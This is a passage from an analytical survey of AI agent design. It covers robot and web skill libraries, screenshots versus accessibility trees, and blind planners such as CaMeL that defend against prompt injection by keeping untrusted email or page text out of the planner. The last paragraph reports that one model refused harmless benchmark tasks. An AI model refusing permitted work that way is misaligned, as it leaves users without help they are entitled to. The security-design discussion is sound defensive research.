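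Early robot systems often used very specific skills, such as a function that stacks objects in a given order, so it was hard to tell how much of their success came from the model and how much from the people who wrote the skills. Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They report on 12 models, although their list names 13, from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 down to small open models. Each model wrote Python programs for a simulated robot on seven tasks, which ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object from one arm to the other, with 100 trials per task in each setting.

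| Setting | Actions | What the agent has to go on | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Skills | Exact object positions from the simulator | One |
| S2 | Skills | Estimates from camera images | One |
| S3 | Primitives, with usage examples | Estimates from camera images | One |
| S4 | Primitives, without examples | Estimates from camera images | One |
| M1 | Skills | As S2, plus printed output and error messages | Several |
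| M2 | Skills | As M1, plus the current camera image | Several |
| M3 | Skills | As M1, plus a text description of the scene and what has changed | Several |
| M4 | Primitives, with usage examples | As M3 | Several |

In the single-turn settings, the agent writes one program and cannot revise it once it starts running. Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. Only the step from S3 to S2 replaces primitives with skills. S4 and S3 differ in their documentation, and S2 and S1 differ in the accuracy of their perception. The models did better in S2 than in S3, even though only S3 gave them usage examples.

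Programs written with primitives crashed more often, but this explains only part of the difference. The project's website, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, also reports that weaker and open models gained the most from skills. This matches the invented example of 20 steps and 4 calls, where the less reliable agent gained from having fewer decisions. Skills also saved time. Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 23.8 seconds to write a cube-stacking program with primitives and 9.6 seconds with skills.

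In *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, even the best models did much worse than people. Seven of the paper's authors wrote scripts with the same functions, and these succeeded in 88.5% of trials. The best models averaged a little over 30%, 56 points lower. That average is probably for S4, the setting the paper uses to compare models with people. The comparison favours the people, who debugged their scripts for hours on the simple tasks and for two to three weeks on each of the hardest, while the models had one attempt.

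A model can fail even with good skills if it calls them in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, stacked one cube on another in 4% of trials with the skills of S2. In one of its programs, the robot moved its gripper to the second cube and opened it without picking up the first. Fu and colleagues then trained the model by trial and error on the same skills, which raised its success rate to 44%. Their own script reached 73%. Most of the model's original failures therefore came from how it used the skills.

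Fu and colleagues caution that skills also limit what an agent can express. In a task to wipe up a spill, one agent with primitives used a vision model to point to the "brown spill" and then SAM 3 to outline the area around that point. If this failed, its program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". Another program skipped the grips with the highest confidence scores because they came from the side, and chose one from above. An agent can't make these choices if the skill makes them internally.

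This loss of flexibility did not outweigh the benefits of skills in the single-turn tests, but the restriction was fairly mild. The agent could still move the robot's gripper to any position within reach and use all of Python to calculate that position. By contrast, an agent whose library only had a skill for stacking objects could not use it to wipe up a spill.

### Feedback, images and descriptions

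Most models did better when they could read their program's output and error messages and then write another program. They often added lines that printed the estimated position of an object, such as a cube, to check whether it had moved.

With feedback, skills no longer gave Gemini 3 Pro an advantage. It did about as well with primitives in M4 as with skills in M3, and better than with skills and no feedback in S2. Fu and colleagues show this comparison only for Gemini, and it slightly favours M4, which included usage examples. The results suggest that a capable model can make up for the lack of ready-made skills by testing and correcting its own code, but this process is slow. A cube-stacking trial took Gemini 20 seconds in S2 and nearly two minutes in M3.

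Adding the camera image in M2 lowered success compared with M1, even though an ideal agent could have ignored the image. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have trouble combining code with pictures of the physical work it controls because their training rarely includes the two together.

In M3, a separate vision model describes the scene in text at the start, then compares the images from before and after each program and describes what changed. Success was higher with these descriptions than with program output alone or with the raw image, even though the image contains more detail.

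However, the descriptions simplified the image and also helped with planning. The vision model was given the task, and it also judged whether the robot had finished. In a trial on a real robot, the agent had to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was stacked under the yellow cube and a green one. The description included the likely need to remove the green cube and then the yellow one, which is most of the plan. The vision model was Gemini 3 Pro, so weaker coding models may have improved partly because a stronger model helped them plan. A description that listed only the objects and their positions would better test whether text is easier to use than images.

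### Skills that agents write

Fu and colleagues also built a complete agent, CaP-Agent0, that works with primitives and a library of skills written by models. They collected functions from successful S3 programs and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out those that recurred and were not tied to one task. The library has nine functions. Most do geometry, such as converting a pixel to a position in the room, and one selects a grip from above.

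CaP-Agent0 also receives the text descriptions from M3. At every turn, it combines nine candidate programs, three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It succeeded in 68.3% of trials on average:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Restack cubes | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Pass an object between arms | 20% |
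| Insert a peg | 0% |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written scripts on four of the seven tasks. The library came from programs for the same seven tasks, so these scores don't show how useful it is on other tasks. On 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or changes the instruction, CaP-Agent0 averaged 18%, while the best of three robot policies trained on demonstrations averaged 13%. CaP-Agent0 kept its primitives throughout, so being restricted to the library doesn't explain its low score on LIBERO-PRO.

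### Can an agent be more accurate than its skills?

Gao and colleagues argue that a better planner cannot make up for inaccurate skills. A program like those in *CaP-X* treats the output of each perception function as correct, so a wrong outline of an object leads to a wrong grip and then to a failed lift. The chance that a whole chain of skills works is the product of the chances that each one works. The planner can rearrange the skills but can't make any of them more accurate, so their accuracy limits how often the chain can succeed. Gao and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they are developing a competing system, HexaAnything, which checks the state of the world as it goes.

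The argument is correct for a program that runs once from start to finish. If a task takes four skill calls and each works 90% of the time, the program succeeds at most 0.9^4 = 66% of the time. But an agent that can repeat each failed call once completes each step 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time and the whole task 96% of the time. This assumes that the agent recognises every failure, that a failed attempt does no lasting damage and that the second attempt is independent of the first.

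Results from cube stacking support the objection. The human-written script, which ran once per trial, succeeded in 73% of trials, while CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 98%. CaP-Agent0 used the same functions that make up the script's skills, so more accurate parts cannot explain its higher score. Better grip choices may explain some of the difference, but the strongest models used their later turns mainly to recover from failed attempts. Gao and colleagues report a similar result for HexaAnything, which outperformed XR-1, a learned robot policy, on household tasks. Those tests left the underlying action model unchanged and added planning, checks and recovery around it.

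Repeated attempts don't help when a skill makes the same mistake every time. In LIBERO-PRO, SAM 3 often outlined a can of tomato sauce when the program called it to find alphabet soup. CaP-Agent0 put the soup in the basket in only 2% of trials when the objects had changed places. Its motion functions also didn't account for collisions, so the arm knocked over nearby objects and spoiled the next attempt.

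A score of zero alone doesn't prove that an agent's skill library made the task impossible. CaP-Agent0 never inserted the peg, but people using the same functions averaged 88.5% across tasks, which is possible only if their scripts inserted it at least about a fifth of the time.

More attempts don't help when a task needs a skill the library lacks. Fu and colleagues asked CaP-Agent0, controlling a real robot, to take the elevator downstairs. The robot stood at an angle to the wall, so the direction to push the button was not obvious. The agent used a standard Python package to fit a plane to the measured 3D points of the wall, then calculated the direction from the plane. A designer would be unlikely to think of including a skill for this, and the agent managed only because it had the raw measurements and could write code.

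Neither team removed the primitives and then set tasks that the skills could not express, so the size of this loss for robots is unknown. The closest comparison is MCPWorld, where an agent limited to a list of functions failed 46 of 201 desktop tasks because it lacked a suitable function.

### Skills on websites

Website skills show how much the quality of a library matters. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, gave five models skills in addition to ordinary clicking and typing, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect of a restriction. The researchers used three existing libraries:

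- Hybrid-Agent has an average of 437 functions per website. People wrote them, and they call the site's own programming interface.
- SkillWeaver has 88 per website. GPT-4o solved tasks that it had set itself, and the system turned its successful runs into functions.
- WALT has 8 per website, probably written by GPT-5-mini, for basic operations such as sorting search results.

One SkillWeaver function finds an order in an online shop, creates an invoice, returns to the order and creates a shipment. The function saves the agent many clicks but works only if the order still needs both an invoice and a shipment.

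The table gives success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, without and with each library.

| Model | Hybrid-Agent | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.9% → 50.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 46.2% → 46.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 24.4% → 28.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 26.2% → 42.7% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 44.5% → 46.6% |
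| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 35.3% → 40.2% |

The human-written functions raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve more images, the gains were 3 to 8 points. The other two libraries had mixed effects, and many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

The large gains do not show that people write better skills than models do. Hybrid-Agent's functions reach the website's back end directly, while the other libraries mostly automate what a user would do in the browser. Hybrid-Agent also started from a weaker harness, which gave the model long, poorly organised text and no screenshots. GPT-5 scored 49.9% with all of Hybrid-Agent's functions, less than the 52.9% it scored in WALT's harness with no skills.

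Skills written by a model mainly helped weaker models. Lou and colleagues had different models write WALT's skills for a Reddit-like site. GPT-5's score fell from 47.4% to 37.7% with GPT-4o's skills and barely changed, at 48.2%, with its own. GPT-5-nano improved with every set, from 17.5% to 24.6% with GPT-4o's skills and to 29.8% with GPT-5's. The site has only about a hundred tasks, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two models is large.

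A strong model can perform worse when it calls an optional skill that doesn't fit the situation. Many of SkillWeaver's functions carry out long sequences that depend on the exact state of the page, and agents sometimes had to recover from errors these functions caused. Agents never used a large share of the functions. Lou and colleagues recommend giving the agent simple, predictable functions that it can combine, and letting it make the decisions that depend on the current page. All three libraries generally increased token use, and only WALT reduced the number of steps.

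The published counts suggest roughly how much these agents would lose if they could use only skills. About 54% of WALT's successful tasks involved no skill, compared with about 24% of SkillWeaver's and 9% of Hybrid-Agent's. An agent restricted to WALT's eight functions per site could therefore lose more than half of its successes, though it might complete some of those tasks with skills. The loss could also be larger, because many of the other successes probably combined skills with clicks. Hybrid-Agent's much broader library would cover more tasks.

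Lou and colleagues also turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions, which the agent could follow, change or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the callable functions or no skills. GPT-5-nano did better with the callable functions, perhaps because it had trouble deciding which instructions to follow. Written skills therefore suit a model that can adapt them, while callable functions help a weaker model by removing decisions it would get wrong.

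On two of the websites, agents did worse without screenshots in all 12 comparisons, although they still had a text version of the page. The average loss was 6.2 points without skills and 3.2 points with them. This fits the theoretical result that an agent with ready-made actions may need less detail about its surroundings. WALT was an exception on one site, where the loss was slightly larger with skills.

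Images helped these web agents but hindered the robot agents in *CaP-X*. Models have probably been trained on far more web pages than pictures of robot arms. The web agents also received a new screenshot as they worked through the page, while the robot agents received an image only after a whole program had run.

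## What is lost when an agent sees a simplified picture of its environment?

An agent that operates a computer sees a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and developers often shorten the text to save tokens. In recent tests, models usually performed better with text than with screenshots, and one model performed better with shortened text than with the full version. Some of the largest gaps between text and screenshots come from tests that also changed the actions available to the agent, so they may overstate the loss from relying on screenshots.

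### One screen in four forms

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes two text versions of the same web page, the dashboard of a program for running an online shop. The page has an "All Store Views" button that opens a menu. The table shows what an agent receives about that button in four common forms of perceptual input.

| Percept | The button as the agent receives it | What the percept leaves out |
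|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the button in its place on the page | The button's coordinates, and everything outside the visible part of the page |
| Full accessibility tree | A number, the name, the type "button" and a note that it opens a menu | Colours, pictures and most of the layout |
| Shortened tree | A number, the name and the type | Also the note about the menu, and similar details such as whether a field is required |
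| Marked screenshot | The picture, with a number drawn on the button | Everything outside the visible part of the page, and a number for any element the marking software missed |

Even a full accessibility tree can fail to convey something that is obvious in a screenshot, such as one element covering another. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking page covered by a privacy dialog. With a screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but repeatedly clicked in the wrong place. With the full tree, it tried to use the page behind the dialog, because the tree listed the elements of both side by side. It completed the task only with a reorganised tree that separated the dialog from the page.

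### When a shorter description works better

Takeshita and colleagues produce the reorganised tree with fixed rules, in three stages:

1. They separate dialogs from the page behind them. The rules look for typical words such as "cookie" and for elements that have appeared since the last step on an otherwise unchanged screen.
2. They merge duplicates, drop irrelevant elements, cut long paragraphs and replace each element's corner position and size with the coordinates of its centre.
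3. They group the remaining elements into regions, such as a taskbar or the main content.

The result was tested with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, on 358 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 15 steps. A task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded.

| Percept | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 25 | 7.0% |
| Full tree | 56 | 15.6% |
| Lines of the tree chosen by a small model | 54 | 15.1% |
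| Reorganised tree | 74 | 20.7% |

The reorganised tree used 22% as many tokens as the full one, but the higher success rate came from combining all three stages, not from the saving in tokens. The second stage does most of the deleting, yet with that stage alone the agent did about as well as with the full tree. With only the first or only the third stage, its success rate fell to 13.4%.

The reorganised tree made the information easier for a fallible model to use. An ideal agent would gain nothing from it, since it could work out the same structure from the full trees. The reorganised tree also included some of the designers' knowledge, because they wrote the rules after studying 145 screens from nine kinds of application. A developer who applied the method to an unfamiliar program would have to write new rules for it.

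The gain of 18 tasks was also uneven. Eight came from the word processor Writer and the mail program Thunderbird, which account for only 38 of the 358 tasks. On the 93 tasks that span several applications, the agent solved ten whichever percept in the table it received, including the screenshot, so something other than the form of the percept probably limited it there.

The screenshot result of 7.0% is suspiciously low. Fan and colleagues measured 30.5% for a Qwen model a quarter of this size that worked from the screen, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. The low score may therefore be due more to the harness, such as how it handled the model's click coordinates, than to information missing from the picture.

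Shortening can also remove information the task needs. The second stage keeps the text around any word that also appears in the user's request, and otherwise keeps only the opening characters of a paragraph. If the user asks the agent to book the meeting Anna wants, and her email gives the time at the end of a long paragraph that shares no words with the request, the rules would delete the time. Letting a small model choose the relevant lines carries a similar risk. With that method, the agent solved two of the 15 Thunderbird tasks, compared with four using the full tree and seven using the reorganised one.

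### Screenshots and structured text on the same tasks

A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, also did better with text in *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital software, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment and recording the answer in the patient's file. An agent must complete every part of a task to pass. The table shows the model's results when it had general guidance on how to use each system.

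| Harness | Percept | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Screenshot | 20 | 14.8% |
| Standard | Accessibility tree | 70 | 51.9% |
| Anthropic's own computer-use tool | Screenshot | 49 | 36.3% |

Within the standard harness, the agent scored 37 points lower with screenshots than with the tree. But the available actions also differed. With the tree, the agent clicked elements by naming them and had commands for downloading and uploading files, while with screenshots it had to give pixel coordinates and had no file commands. The tree also covered the whole page, whereas the screenshot covered only the visible part.

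The agent solved 29 more tasks with Anthropic's tool than with screenshots in the standard harness. Anthropic's tool also used screenshots, so the percept cannot explain that part of the gap. The difference was largest on the 15 tasks that involve ordering medical equipment, all of which require the agent to transfer documents. The agent solved none of these in the standard harness and 11 with Anthropic's tool. The remaining gap between Anthropic's tool and the tree is 15.6 points, some of which may also come from the different actions.

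The trees in this test were unusually good because every element had a clear, stable identifier, which Bedi and colleagues say real hospital systems typically lack. *EntWorld* (2026), which tested agents on business software, found that older programs often have incomplete trees. Agents in those tests still did better overall with the tree than with a screenshot, and best with both. However, the tree's lowest-level elements alone could take tens of thousands of tokens.

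The newest models can do well from screenshots alone. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across six platforms. They used screenshots because trees are incomplete or missing in some applications. On Linux, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved between 85% and 96% of 48 tasks, compared with 74.6% for people. Adding a tree could improve those scores only a little.

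The same models did far worse on iPhones. Gemini 4 Argon solved 46 of the 48 Linux tasks but only 9 of the 48 iPhone tasks, although it received screenshots in both cases. A general weakness at reading screens can't explain this gap. The iPhone's controls, such as picker wheels and on-screen keyboards, may be harder to operate or less familiar to the model. Running the iPhone tasks with an accessibility tree would show how much of the difficulty comes from reading the screen.

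### The effect on steps and delay

Adding an accessibility tree to a screenshot gives the agent more information, but it can also slow the agent down. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) tested Agent S2, based on GPT-4.1, on one task from each of nine applications. The agent took 161 steps in total with screenshots alone, 216 with the tree as well, and 136 with the tree and a marked screenshot.

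These totals combine tasks with very different results. In the image editor GIMP, the tree cut the steps from 49 to 17, and marks cut them further, to 12. In three office programs, the agent with the tree reached the 50-step limit. Abhyankar and colleagues note that trees for such programs can contain thousands of elements. They also cut off the tree at 10,000 tokens, so the agent may have received a long list without the useful part. Nine tasks are too few to establish which percept is fastest in general.

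The tree adds delay because the computer took between 3 and 26 seconds to produce it, and the agent then had to process its text at every step. Extra steps also add delay, because Agent S2 repeats its planning and checking at every step, and these took 87% of its time on a larger sample of 39 tasks. An observation that uses fewer tokens per step can therefore still slow the agent down if it leads to more steps.

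Marks help an agent that knows what to click but can't find its position. According to Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, they can also clutter the picture or draw the agent towards marked areas that don't matter. Marks made almost no difference in older OSWorld results that Abhyankar and colleagues list, where GPT-4V solved 11.4% of tasks with a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and 11.5% with marks.

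### A view that the agent has to move

A percept can also leave out information that the agent could go and look at. This was an issue for programs that play StarCraft II, where players command armies on a map much larger than the screen. A human player sees a coarse overview of the whole map, but full detail only where the camera points.

*StarCraft II* (2017), a paper by DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, describes another option for programs, a "raw" interface that lists every visible unit on the map with its position and health. The game still hides enemies that no friendly unit can see, but the program doesn't have to move a camera. The paper considers using this interface cheating in a comparison with people because it provides significant additional information.

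The raw interface also simplifies actions. A person selects a unit, chooses what it should do and then picks a target. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, one raw action can combine all three.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two top players in December 2018, using "a different user interface" from theirs (*Learning to Play*, 2026) with no camera restriction (*TStarBot-X*, 2020). DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera. In January 2019, the company announced that this version was almost as strong in its internal ratings, but it lost a public game to MaNa, one of the two players. The loss is weak evidence that the camera restriction hurt performance, because it was a single game and this version had trained for only a week.

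Later that year, DeepMind reported that a version limited to a camera view and a capped rate of actions still reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. The result doesn't show how much these limits weakened the program, because DeepMind had also improved its training since the earlier version.

Even a direct comparison would not isolate the effect of seeing less, because the virtual camera in *AlphaStar Unplugged* does more than hide many details of units outside the view. It also prevents some actions from targeting anything there, and moving it takes time that the player could use to give commands.

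The number of actions per minute is an equally imperfect measure of how fair an interface is. *TStarBot-X* describes a program from outside DeepMind that also played without the camera restriction. It averaged 10% fewer actions per minute than AlphaStar, and its peak rate was 49% lower. The paper concludes that the program gained little from its action interface. But if one raw action replaces three ordinary ones, a program can take fewer actions than a person and still get more done.

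### What the agent receives of its own past

A harness also determines how much of the agent's earlier work stays in the prompt. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, the agent receives its three most recent observations and a list of all its past actions. In *OS-Omni*, the agent receives the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, although people need an average of 67.5 steps for the paper's tasks.

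Some failures in *OS-Omni* look like memory failures. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues list lost information as a common type of error. A three-step history window probably contributes to it, though agents with longer histories can make such mistakes too.

Giving the agent a place for notes only partly solves the problem. Bedi and colleagues provided one, but the agents often failed to record details they needed later. An agent may not know that an insurance number matters until it reaches a form that requires it. A person would then go back and look it up, but these agents rarely did and often ran out of steps.

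The way a harness handles history may also partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored very differently in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

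Context management determines which parts of a long record stay in the model's input, and in what form. In a game without instructions, earlier moves and their results are the main evidence about the rules. A model that loses this record may have to repeat its experiments, even if it sees the current state perfectly.

The 37-point difference cannot be attributed to that record alone, because context management can also preserve the model's own earlier reasoning, which is not information about the game. The features may also suit the way OpenAI trained Astra, since OpenAI designed them for its own models. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models.

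### Which omissions matter

Omitting a detail does the most harm when the task depends on it and the agent has no other way to get it. For example, when Aggarwal and Welleck withheld the image of a chart from their coding agent, the agent could not work out by reasoning what the chart looked like. By contrast, deleting duplicate entries from an accessibility tree saves tokens without losing any information.

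Many details matter only for some tasks. A developer can leave these out and let the agent request them. Suppose the agent normally receives a shortened tree with 22% of the tokens of the full one, as in the test by Takeshita and colleagues, and can ask for the full tree at any step. If it asks on a share q of its steps, the trees it receives contain an average of (0.22 + q) times as many tokens per step as the full tree. This saves tokens as long as q is below 78%, not counting the extra calls to the model.

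There is some evidence that having an agent check a page again is worth the extra steps. Shen, Bai and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter model on 62 web tasks, three times each. When the model declared a task finished, they told it to check the page again before giving its final answer. One check raised the success rate from 23.8% to 26.1%, and further checks raised it to at least 28%. Prompting the model to think longer at each step, even several times, raised it to no more than about 26%. These differences amount to a few runs each, and repeated checks sometimes led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

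Asking also works only if the agent can tell that something is missing. If a paragraph ends in "text shortened, 200 words omitted", the agent can ask for the rest, but a paragraph that is cut off without a notice may look complete. The line "two afternoon events" has the same weakness, because it gives the agent no sign that it should ask for the calendar itself.

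## What is lost when the planner never sees the environment?

In single-shot planning, the planner, the model that decides what to do, writes the whole plan, with all its branches, before the task starts. It therefore gets no information about the current screen, not even a shortened accessibility tree. In the main desktop test, an agent built this way repeated 28% of a strong model's successes on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts. On tasks with documented functions instead of a screen, the two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 points.

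### A planner that writes a program

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One sees only the user's request and decides what to do, while the other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included two of AgentDojo's creators, turns this idea into a program. For the request to book the half hour that Anna asked for, it works like this:

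1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program in a form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program, which fetches Anna's email and passes it to the second model, the reader.
3. The reader extracts the proposed time, and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
4. The program checks the calendar and follows the branch for a free slot or the one for a clash.

The planner can refer to the variable but never receives its value, "three o'clock". Hostile text in the email therefore can't add an action to the plan, although it can still affect a value or the choice between existing branches.

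Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to the desktop in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A desktop is harder to plan for than a calendar function because the planner can't see which application is open or where any button is. The program it writes has to call a function such as "find the search box", and a vision model locates the box on the screen and returns its coordinates.

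The researchers instruct the planner to follow a method they call NOVA, which repeats three steps. The program first has the vision model describe the screen. It then has a language model check whether the description fits a predicted condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It acts only after this check.

One task is "Browse the natural products database", and the computer starts with drugs.com open. GPT-5's plan is a program that first tests whether the screen shows a website, an empty search page or the desktop. It then looks for a cookie banner, using four descriptions of the button that would close it. If a website is open, the program tries the site's own search box, checks whether the results look relevant, and otherwise searches the web.

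The correct route goes through a page about medications and a list of categories, which the planner has no way to learn. Planners also tended to leave the site for another database they had learned about in training, so the researchers added advice to explore the current site first.

All these precautions make the plans long. The table compares average plans for AgentDojo, where the agent has a fixed set of functions, with those for OSWorld.

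| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, general prompt | OSWorld, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the plan | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

On any given attempt, about half of the calls in a NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run. Forty branches can still cover many desktop states if the branches lead back to the same next step. If each of ten steps can leave the screen in one of three states, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories, but a program whose branches all rejoin this way needs only 30 branches. For example, after closing a cookie banner, the plan continues as if the banner had never appeared. The difficult cases are those where different screens require different plans from then on.

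The fallbacks seem worth their length. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, the agent solved 35 with NOVA and 11 with the general prompt. But the general prompt also lacked the function for testing conditions and the advice on navigation, so the fallbacks may not account for the whole difference. NOVA is also derived from plans that had succeeded on OSWorld, and it may work less well on tasks unlike those in that benchmark.

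A person can also inspect a written plan before it runs, although checking 213 lines with 40 branches takes time.

### How much performance survives on the desktop?

Foerster and colleagues first ran three models as ordinary agents on the 339 OSWorld tasks that scripts can grade, with one attempt and at most 15 steps per task. They then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, this time under the restricted design, in which the model only read the screen and a separate planner, apparently GPT-5, wrote the program.

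| Model reading the screen | Solved as an ordinary agent | Solved again, one attempt | Solved again, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |

The paper's headline claim that the design retains "up to 57%" of frontier models' performance comes from the last cell of the Claude row. The restricted agent had five attempts there and the ordinary agent had one, so 28.4% is the fairer estimate of retention. Even that estimate lacks a baseline, because the researchers did not report how many of the 109 tasks the ordinary agent would solve a second time.

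The ordinary agent could also have done better with more steps. Claude scored 37.7% with 15 steps by OSWorld's own scoring, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. The test can't show how many of the additional tasks solved with 50 steps a restricted agent would also have solved.

Within five attempts, the restricted version of Claude solved 11 of 12 tasks in VSCode and 7 of 8 in Thunderbird, but only 4 of 13 in the spreadsheet program and none of 4 in VLC. Perhaps a planner can predict a code editor's menus more easily than the layout of a spreadsheet it has never seen, though each program had only a few tasks.

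For the small model UI-TARS, the paper reports an improvement from 24.4% to 29.0%, a relative gain of 19%. But the higher score allows three attempts and the lower one only one, and both count as solved 30 tasks that OSWorld can't grade automatically. On the 339 graded tasks, with one attempt each, the ordinary agent solved 60 (17.7%) and the restricted agent 51 (15.0%). The restriction therefore lowered the success rate by 2.7 points.

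Despite that small difference, the two agents solved largely different tasks. If the same runs underlie both sets of figures, the restricted agent solved 25 of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, and 26 that it hadn't. Those 26 gains probably come from GPT-5, a much stronger model that planned for the restricted agent. UI-TARS has 7 billion parameters and had to plan for itself when it ran as an ordinary agent.

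The experiment therefore makes two changes at once, using a better planner and hiding the screen from it. Separating their effects would require a third agent, in which GPT-5 sees the screen and UI-TARS finds the buttons. The Claude results have the same weakness and may also understate how much Claude would lose if it had to plan its own actions without seeing the screen.

### Better planners, more plans and higher costs

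Replacing the model that reads the screen made little difference. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, the restricted agent solved 39 within five attempts with UI-TARS as the reader, 40 with OpenCUA and 41 with Claude.

Replacing the planner mattered more. Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners on 17 of these tasks. Within five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 tasks, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven planners solved between 4 and 6 each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 5. The researchers conclude that the planner largely determines performance, and they expect blind planning to lose less as reasoning models improve.

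However, GPT-5 took the lead only after the first attempt. It solved 3 tasks on its first try, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 5. Its later attempts used different plans and solved 9 more tasks. Claude and the two Gemini models wrote much the same plan each time, so further attempts helped them little. On this small set of tasks, GPT-5 was better at producing varied plans than at writing one good plan.

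A developer can generate several plans at once, because no plan depends on how another one failed. With 20 attempts, the Claude-based agent reached about 73%. But a user benefits only if something can pick the right plan in advance or undo the failed ones. Otherwise, five attempts to invite Anna to a meeting may send her five invitations.

The restricted design also uses more tokens. On the 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, the ordinary UI-TARS agent used 1.8 million tokens and the CaMeL version used 3.4 million, or 1.88 times as many. Most of the planner's cost comes from the text it writes, and total output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. The CaMeL runs cost $5.40, including $3.90 for the planner but excluding UI-TARS, which ran on the researchers' own hardware.

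A related design from Microsoft, Fides, calls the planner again at every step but hides the results of earlier steps from it. The original planner can't choose between branches because it doesn't know how any check turned out. Foerster and colleagues therefore let it see yes-or-no answers. A planner could in principle piece together the whole screen by asking enough of these questions, so they also capped calls at 70 per task.

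This agent solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five, compared with 25 and 39 for CaMeL. Calling the planner at every step brought no clear benefit when it received so little new information between calls. It also cost far more, because the planner processed the whole history each time. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, and the 17 tasks cost $76.07.

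### Planning blind with documented functions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, delegates work to specialised agents. When it delegates, the orchestrator's program can insert text from a database into an instruction, and the next agent's planner then reads that untrusted text as if the user had written it. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instruction.

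This comparison isolates the effect of the restriction better than the desktop one because the same model fills every role, with and without the restriction. AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance, and the researchers kept 112 of its tasks after removing 29 that no agent could complete as written. MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and keeps its 97 user tasks. The table gives success rates without an attack, first for ordinary agents and then for multi-CaMeL.

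| Model | AssetOpsBench | Capability cost (points) | MultiAgentDojo | Capability cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.9% | 20.5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 79.5% | 8.0 | 86.6% → 66.0% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 48.2% | 33.0 | 78.4% → 24.7% | 53.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 50.9% | 25.0 | 76.3% → 26.8% | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% → 26.8% | 37.5 | 27.8% → 7.2% | 20.6 |

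Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the cost as modest for the strongest models. That is generous, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 20 points on one of the two benchmarks. Fable 5's loss on MultiAgentDojo was small, at three tasks out of 45, but the researchers had excluded another 52 tasks because the model refused to do harmless work. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5 falls from 69.1% to 52.6%, a loss of 16.5 points.

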